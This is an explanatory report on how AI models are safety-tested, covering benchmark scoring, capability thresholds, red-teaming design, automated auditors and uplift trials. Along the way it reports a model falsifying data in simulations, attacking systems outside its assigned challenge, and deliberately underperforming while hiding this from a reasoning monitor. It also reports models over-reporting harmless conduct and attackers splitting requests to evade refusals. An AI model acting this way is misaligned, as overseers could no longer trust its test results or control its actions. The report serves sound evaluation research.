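| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where differences in score reflect inconsistent marking more than better replies. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that test have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on the original have. This is a reason to prefer HealthBench Professional for comparing models, but showing that patients do better takes human trials.

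The adjustment for length matters because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On the original HealthBench, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. GPT-5.5's replies averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's 1,760. GPT-5.5 led by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment, but the adjustment puts Astra, the newer model, ahead, so the ranking depends on the size of the length penalty. Scores also depend on how the test is set up. OpenAI revised all of Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September, nearly three weeks after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the first run.

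### Testing only the most severe tasks

The Last Ones covers one kind of attack on one network, and HealthBench covers a tiny fraction of the health questions people ask. For the most severe harms, developers have been able to get around this narrow coverage by testing whether a model can cause those harms at all, instead of sampling everything it might do.

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone shut down a power grid. The developer picks tasks that an attacker would have to master first and that are somewhat easier than the real attack. It then gives the model every advantage, including good tools, expert prompting, many attempts and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the model still fails, an ordinary user with worse tools and prompts should not be able to get it to succeed at the real attack. The developer can then rule out that harm for every conversation,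 without knowing what the conversations will be about.

Developers build this reasoning into capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. The two relevant here are High and Critical, from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023.

The reasoning still partly applies in biology. OpenAI treats Astra as High there, meaning that the model might give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A model reaches the Critical level if it could help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or could complete the whole process by itself. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional Critical threshold on all four tests. In one, it had to predict how well variants of a virus shell would package genetic material, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.600. In another,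 it had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals, and it scored 0.45 at best, against a threshold of 0.75.

The argument holds only if success on the tests is necessary for the harm. OpenAI acknowledges that it had difficulty setting thresholds for the three newest tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A model could also fall short on these tests and still help with a biological attack by a route they don't cover.

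Testers must also elicit as much ability from the model as a determined attacker would. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra can do, because more training, longer runs or different software around the model could reveal more ability. Refusals can also look like a lack of ability. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score was 90%.

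Even a sound argument of this kind covers only severe harm. A model that can't attack a power grid might still help thousands of petty criminals write convincing fraudulent e-mails, and the total damage could be large.

### What changes when a model passes

If the model fails the severe tasks, the developer can ignore most of the variety in how people use it. If it passes, the developer knows that the harm is possible, but not how often it will happen. That depends on who asks, how they phrase their requests, how often the model refuses and whether anyone intervenes, so the developer again has to consider the whole range of use.

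OpenAI reached this point in cybersecurity with Astra. It had released its first model at the High level in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later.

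A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them (code that takes advantage of the flaws). It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The fixed tests were only part of OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI had already retired the two fixed tests it used for the High level because models had become too good at them. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. OpenAI then put together a test of 20 more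 recently published flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI also set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. On the operating system, Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

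Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These results do not contradict OpenAI's, because Irregular used different targets. It is debatable whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" systems. But a developer that has seen its model break into a well-protected browser can no longer argue that the model is unable to do so, even if the model fails against many other targets.

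OpenAI's case for releasing Astra therefore rests on safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added monitoring, and limited access to the most advanced hacking features. On one set of prompts written to get around its cybersecurity refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and other safeguards would stop some of the attempts, so the remaining 8.5% doesn't estimate how often attackers will succeed. Attackers can also try again, or split an attack into permissible pieces across several accounts, a threat OpenAI considered. A score on a fixed set of prompts can't establish how well the safeguards will hold up against these tactics.

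### Why harmful advice has no ceiling

Evaluators could never avoid broad testing this way for harmful advice, because there is no difficult task that a model must be able to do before its bad advice can hurt someone. Breaking into a hardened browser takes rare skill, so a model that lacks the skill is safer. But recommending the wrong dose of a medicine takes no skill, and a weak model may do it more often than a strong one.

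A model that does well when developers test it on the hardest medical questions may still be unsafe to trust with easy ones. It may identify a rare disease from a list of symptoms, but agree with someone who wants to stop taking their heart tablets because they feel fine. That question is medically simple, but the pressure to agree makes it risky, and the harm can be as severe as that from a missed diagnosis.

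Testers therefore have to cover many ordinary situations, and preferably whole conversations. OpenAI tests mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance with simulated users, whose messages depend on the model's previous replies, so problems have time to develop. It built these tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. The tests can show whether Astra handles difficult conversations better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how often users will get harmful advice.

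### Changes in tone and format

In the warmth study that Bengio and colleagues cite, retraining models to sound warmer led to more errors but barely changed their benchmark scores. The increase was largest when the user's message expressed sadness. Few questions in exam-style benchmarks do, which helps explain why the scores barely changed. Testers could look for the problem with fairly little effort by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a mistaken belief or a mention of distress added. A difference between the two scores would show a deployer that the model's accuracy depends on the user's mood or beliefs.

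The format of a question can also change the score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 220 questions to five models, once with a list of possible answers and once without. The main results were as follows, with a higher score meaning a safer or more accurate answer:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
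| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also affected which model scored highest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led the multiple-choice version with 57%, but Claude Opus 4.6 led the open-ended version with 75% to GPT-5.2's 60%. A deployer who wanted the model least likely to flatter users would choose a different one depending on which version's results they used.

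Gringras used a program to extract the multiple-choice answers and a language model to judge the open-ended ones. The gaps between formats therefore reflect both the format and the marking method, and do not prove that the models behaved less safely in one format. Some samples were also small, with only 30 questions from TruthfulQA. Gringras discloses that Opus 4.6 was the main model used to build the testing software, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model. Even so, a developer that reports a sycophancy score without the format omits a detail that could change the score by 20 points.

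Gringras tested the effect of scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work, in a larger experiment with about 60,000 scored answers from six models. Two common designs lowered average safety scores by less than one point. A third, called map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered them by 7.3 points. Much of that loss seems to come from the test itself, because splitting a question usually removed the list of possible answers. When Gringras put the lists back for a subset of questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing.

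Individual models changed much more than the averages across models did. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy test and Llama 4 gained 18.8 points on the same questions, while the overall average barely moved. A deployer therefore has to test its own combination of model and scaffold, because it can't predict how that combination will behave from an average or from another company's results.

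### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for it by counting mentions of a test in the chain of thought, the reasoning many models write before they answer. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. For GPT-5.5, it found them in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

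Models are less likely to mention being tested when the test is more realistic. When OpenAI replayed its own employees' past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay was therefore much less obviously a test than Apollo's tests were, but Astra's rate was still higher than the 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done.

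A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is if the model does things in a simulation that it would not do to real people. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often noted in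 its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. However, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking real systems.

OpenAI tried to remove the effect of awareness from its replayed coding tasks by excluding every case in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its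 thoughts 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model could also fail a test of dangerous ability on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. Astra was following instructions, and there is no evidence that it held back on the biology tests. But the argument that it falls short of the Critical level in biology depends on its low scores being genuine, and reading its reasoning is no longer a dependable way to check that.

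## Open-ended probing by experts and by automated testers

A fixed test can only find the problems its designers thought to look for. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of test a directed evaluation. Evaluators choose a harm and measure an observable result that stands for it. For cyberattack assistance, they might count how many known flaws a model can exploit. In an exploratory evaluation, people probe a model without a fixed list of questions to find out what might go wrong. For example, a security specialist might spend a week with the model and list everything that seemed dangerous.

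Rauh and colleagues reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations from before 2024 and found few or none for several kinds of harm that researchers had already described. Such a review can't cover harms that nobody has described, and finding those harms is the main reason for open-ended probing.

Red-teaming can be directed or exploratory, depending on the instructions. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early Anthropic study, released a record of 38,961 attacks on language models. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) quotes that study's instructions as "make the AI behave badly". The instructions for other exercises name a single subject, such as medicine or cybersecurity.

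### How an exercise works

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, and found wide variation at almost every step. The first step is to choose the testers, who have ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security practitioners. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people who do red-teaming in China or work closely with it, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. The sample is small and from one country, but it suggests that a "red-teamer" may be an engineer or product manager with no training in the harm under test.

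Testers' professional background affects what they notice. A security specialist mainly wants to know whether an answer works. If a model writes an exploit, the specialist can run it on a test machine, see which versions of the software it affects, and judge whether it would save an attacker time compared with what is already public. The specialist also watches for routine steps that together amount to a break-in.

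Clinicians can't test a reply on a patient, so they have to imagine how it would affect the person who wrote the message, who may have only hinted at the problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) studies mental-health replies using harms that include supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions, encouraging manic behaviour, reinforcing a distorted body image and encouraging avoidance in anxious people. A reply that encourages avoidance by telling someone to skip a party they are dreading may sound kind and contain nothing false, so a security specialist would probably pass it.

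The organisers then brief the testers. Instructions for human testers usually begin with an objective, often include rules about what not to do, and sometimes list suggested topics. Some don't include a definition of what would count as harmful.

Testers' access ranges from a chat window to an API to a working agent, and their time from thirty minutes to two weeks. Time limits can determine what they find. A tester with only an afternoon would have missed Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser.

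Some organisers accept free-form notes and others require a template. A record should at least contain the exact requests and answers, the model version, the tools available and the number of attempts. Testers often leave out failed attempts, which are needed to work out how reliably the problem occurs.

To judge severity, testers have to separate two easily confused questions: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether the output could cause harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction, and its rule for marking answers weighs the two questions differently by subject. The rule counts hacking instructions as a failure by the model even if the steps wouldn't work, but counts fake news only if the story could plausibly do harm. Another team could reasonably do the reverse, since hacking instructions that don't work may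 do less damage than a believable lie.

After the developer has made a fix, the testers should repeat the request many times. Suppose it got a harmful answer one time in 20 before the fix. If the fix did nothing, there would still be a 36% chance that 20 new attempts all got harmless answers. The testers would need 59 harmless answers in a row to rule out an unchanged rate with 95% confidence. They also need to try new wordings, in case the fix covers only the one they reported, and legitimate requests, in case the model now refuses those too.

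A developer that hosts its own model can apply a fix for every user at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers of open-weight models can't do this because they can't make people update the copies they have downloaded.

### How the instructions and the team change the findings

Feffer and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect of instructions. They took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and had a language model rewrite each one to name one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or to autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model followed each version to produce 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five models, for 22,500 attempts in total. An automatic judge could score 20,812 of the results.

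| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The differences are larger for particular models and subjects than they are on average. On GLM-5.2, the strongest of the five models, attacks on the broad theme of physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% when the instructions were more specific. For psychological harm across all five models, the most specific instructions worked best. An organiser who used the same level of detail for every subject would therefore find fewer failures in some subjects for reasons that have little to do with the model.

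Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change in the model under test by about 1.31. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model. But the five models came from only two developers, and a more varied group would probably have increased the figure for models. The results for examples and definitions are also less certain than the rest, because each of the five original instructions either had them or did not, so some other difference among the instructions could explain the results.

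The testers in this experiment were also language models, which might respond to instructions differently from people. *STAR* (2024) provides some evidence about people. The project's organisers built instructions from a set of parameters to make separate exercises easier to compare. The instructions targeted gender stereotypes and racial bias, which became the most common topics in the resulting conversations but were not the most common in exercises with a broader focus. The project also matched raters to the demographic groups that a harm concerns and had an arbitrator weigh the arguments when raters disagreed.

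If instructions, time and people all affect the findings, two teams may find different things in the same model. How much their findings overlap can help the developer estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, known as capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 distinct failures and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the failures that exist, the total is

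20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

The two teams found 30 failures between them, which leaves an estimated 30 undiscovered. The estimate assumes the teams worked independently and all failures are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A developer can apply a similar check to repeated sessions by one team. If the latest session produced mostly new failures, it is too early to stop testing.

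Public comparisons of different testers' findings are hard to find. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's released models for sycophancy, willingness to support misuse and other problems. Each company used its own in-house evaluations, so a difference between their findings could come from the tests as easily as from the testers. Anthropic reported later that year that a new automated tool could approximately recreate the results. This shows that a company can repeat its own work, but an outside team with a different brief might still find something else.

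### When raters disagree about harm

Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists used a shared guide to score each reply on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum.

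The psychiatrists agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and most on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Some were also consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different ideas of good care. One approach put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and a third stressed cultural background. If a message hints at suicide, a psychiatrist who puts safety first might want the model to give a crisis number immediately, while one who prioritizes engagement might worry that this would end the conversation.

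If the disagreements were random, more raters would solve the problem. The reliability of the average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the reliability of one. If r is 0.2, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of 16 has 0.80. But Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging can't resolve differences of principle. Sixteen psychiatrists could produce a very stable score for a reply that half of them consider dangerous. HealthBench Consensus avoids this by keeping only criteria that several physicians share, but that leaves out the disputed cases. For self-harm, it would probably be more useful to report how the raters split and to look again at any reply that one of them found dangerous.

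The three psychiatrists were a small group and judged single replies without any patient history. Other raters have agreed much more closely. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated the harmfulness of replies to one another's prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.80 overall, with 0.82 for GPT-4o but only 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. This gap may arise because agreement scores tend to fall when most answers are alike and the remaining differences are mostly borderline. If so, raters may agree less as models get safer.

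Automatic graders disagree too. Wan and colleagues ran eight of them on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 answers, nearly all of which a human annotator had judged harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers the annotator had marked as harmful.

The choice of grader could reverse the ranking of the models. With one grader, the failure rate was 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, though that difference could be due to chance. With OpenAI's moderation tool, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. With human labels, they were 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to show which model failed more often. One of the researchers did the labelling, and they acknowledge that an annotator may be able to check computer code but not a claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

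Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or let graders decide what counted as harmful.

### Automated testers

Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In one experiment in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), 78% of the testing model's questions contained the word "invisible", because the model kept repeating a pattern that had worked. Paid human testers also wrote a different mix of questions. For example, 36% of theirs were offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model's, which suggests that the two approaches find different failures.

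Newer tools run whole conversations. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. One seed describes a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them through a drip. A model called the auditor plays the patient, writes any background instructions, and invents the results of any tools that the tested model uses. If a line of conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. Researchers then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

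Anthropic released Petri with 111 seeds and tried them on 14 models. Five models each served as auditor, producing 555 conversations with each tested model. The same five judged every conversation, giving 2,775 sets of scores per tested model. In early versions, the auditors asked leading questions, gave up too soon or set up obviously artificial scenes. Anthropic says these problems have lessened but not disappeared. It also found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family.

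Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, and measures to make it harder for a model to recognise the test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) addresses the same problem by starting from records of real, harmless coding sessions, because an auditor that invents a whole setting can produce contrived scenes that reveal the test to the model.

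Bloom, a companion to Petri, tests models for one behaviour that a researcher describes (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). It analyses the description, writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, plays them through with the tested model, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours, including sycophancy towards users with delusions, in 16 models. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model, or 19,200 in total.

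Bloom's makers checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of 11 models. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably helped Opus. The correlation measures the judge's agreement with Bloom's makers, and a psychiatrist might have scored the conversations about delusions differently.

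### New concerns or variants of old ones

These tools may widen the coverage of testing, or they may just produce many versions of concerns people already had. Anthropic's experience points mostly to the second. It found current models fairly weak at inventing strategies from scratch but effective at turning one seed into a set of similar ones. The 555 conversations with each model all began from the same 111 seeds, so they cover much less than 555 separate ideas would. Bloom lets researchers set the variety directly. At one setting, 50 scenarios contain ten distinct ideas, each with four variations.

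The choice of testing model matters, just as the choice of people does for a human team. For one trait that Gupta and colleagues studied, a model with the trait and a model without it scored about one point apart when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and about six points apart when other testing models did.

Variants of a known concern still have some value. An automated tester can follow the concern through more settings and longer conversations than a human team could, and can turn up unexpected details. Petri's transcripts showed several models trying to report apparent wrongdoing by a simulated employer. Anthropic had looked for this before, but it used the transcripts to identify four factors that might influence the behaviour, and then tested them separately. Models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. Automated testers therefore seem good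 at exploring concerns that somebody has already raised. To find new concerns, developers still depend mainly on people with varied expertise and on what users do after release.

### What a finding proves

A red team that gets a harmful answer proves that the model can give one. This does not show how often the public will get the same answer, because testers choose their requests to cause failures and keep trying until they succeed. It also does not show that anyone would come to harm, since a user might ignore the advice and an attacker might already know what the model said.

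Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety and, as Kaur's calculations suggest, its strength depends on how likely the team was to find a serious flaw if there was one. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of such a flaw, and the team would find it 40% of the time. After a clean result, the chance is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

If the team would find the flaw 90% of the time, a clean result would reduce the chance that the model has it to 9%. Developers rarely know this detection rate, but they can estimate it by planting flaws. Gupta and colleagues created ten altered models, each with an unusual trait, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the originals. The tenth model's trait was self-promotion, and the original promoted itself just as much. This is a good result for a directed evaluation, but the researchers had specified which trait Bloom should look for.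 The detection rate for flaws that nobody has named is probably much lower, and Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover.

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that its purpose is to find what other evaluators should measure. Rauh and colleagues describe exploratory evaluation as a source of questions for directed evaluation, and Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to find out how widespread it is. This is a good answer as long as somebody does the measuring. If a clinician notices that a model encourages anxious people to avoid what they fear, Bloom can count how often it does so across hundreds of conversations, and a developer can compare the new version with the old one. The count would still describe conversations that a model made up, and Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate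 alignment failures* describes evaluations like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

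## Trials that measure what people do with a model's help

A model can write a working exploit that a beginner never manages to run, or give sound medical advice to someone who then ignores it. Testing the model alone would miss both problems. To find out what people achieve with a model, researchers run uplift trials, in which they give the model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other tools they already have, and it can be zero or negative.

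### How an uplift trial works

In these trials, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and give everyone the same task. Without random assignment, the groups may differ in other ways. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The organiser, Hack The Box, reported larger gains among experienced teams. But nobody assigned agents to teams at random, so the experienced teams with agents might have done better anyway.

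*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a trial of Llama 3 in which Meta used a different design. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them hacking experts, spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine, then an hour on another with both the search engine and the model. If an employee did better in the second hour, the model might be the reason, but so might practice or an easier challenge.

The measured gain from a model depends on which tools the comparison group uses. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with a search engine, 20% with last year's model and 25% with a new one. The new model's gain is 2.5-fold over the search engine but only 1.25-fold over last year's model. If a developer compared each new model only with the previous one, four successive 1.25-fold gains would more than double novices' success rate, though no single release would appear to raise it much. Many developers'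 capability thresholds don't specify whether the people in the baseline already use AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

Keeping AI away from the comparison group is also becoming difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now include AI-written answers and that participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. Both would improve the comparison group's results and make the uplift look smaller. Anthropic has dealt with the AI-written search answers by limiting that group to the kind of online resources available in 2023.

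The researchers then have to decide how many people to recruit. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a share p₁ of people succeed without the model and p₂ succeed with it, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here z₁ depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and z₂ on the power they want. For a one-sided test (one that looks only for an improvement) with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 8.6. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% then requires about 86 people per group, while detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, also a doubling, requires about 470.

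*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims of cause and effect. At that rate, the same one-sided test would require about 150 people instead of 86. Stricter limits make sense for claims that a product works. But in safety testing, missing a real danger is usually the worse mistake, and a stricter limit makes it more likely unless the researchers recruit more people.

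### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with hands-on laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them by the hour. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had written goals but no instructions.

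One group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other group could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Everyone was trained to use chatbots for four hours before being randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

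The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

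The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which required about 75 people per group. Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. The internet group's actual rate was 6.6%, and a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which means a success rate of about 12%.

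After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get more information from the same participants. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any improvement. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, but the interval still includes a decrease of about a quarter. It also includes a doubling, which would matter if many people were trying. The trial provides some evidence against very large gains from these models, but it doesn't establish uplift or rule it out.

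The model group also got further before giving up. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks that followed a basic skills exercise, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already completed the earlier ones.

One possible reason the models did not help more, despite doing well on written biology tests, is that novices do not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Also, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think them less useful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. More practice with chatbots might not have improved the results,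 because participants who used the models more heavily did not do significantly better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

Trials with written or computer-based tasks can give much larger figures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one in which access to models multiplied the accuracy of 57 novices by 4.16. This doesn't conflict with the laboratory result, since answering a question about biology is different from doing the work by hand. The ratio also depends on how well people do without a model. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the internet group succeeded at one of the core tasks, so no model could have quadrupled that rate.

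### Novice and technical hackers

The strongest trial in offensive security is probably the one that the research institute RAND ran for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants were either novices or technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, but the trial was about attackers below expert level.

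Participants attempted three attack chains from start to finish. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. These differences were generally not statistically significant. If the two skill levels had about equal numbers, each comparison had only about 39 people per group, and the margin of error could be as large as 22 points. The 18-point gain could therefore be due to chance or reflect a real and important effect.

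Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding, because AI seemed to give people enough skill or motivation to continue. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. The speed figures also include only people who finished, so they would understate AI's benefit if it helped weaker novices to finish slowly.

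Safeguards affected the results too. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial measured help from models that sometimes refuse, whereas Hong and colleagues had the classifiers turned off. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards might get more help than RAND's participants did.

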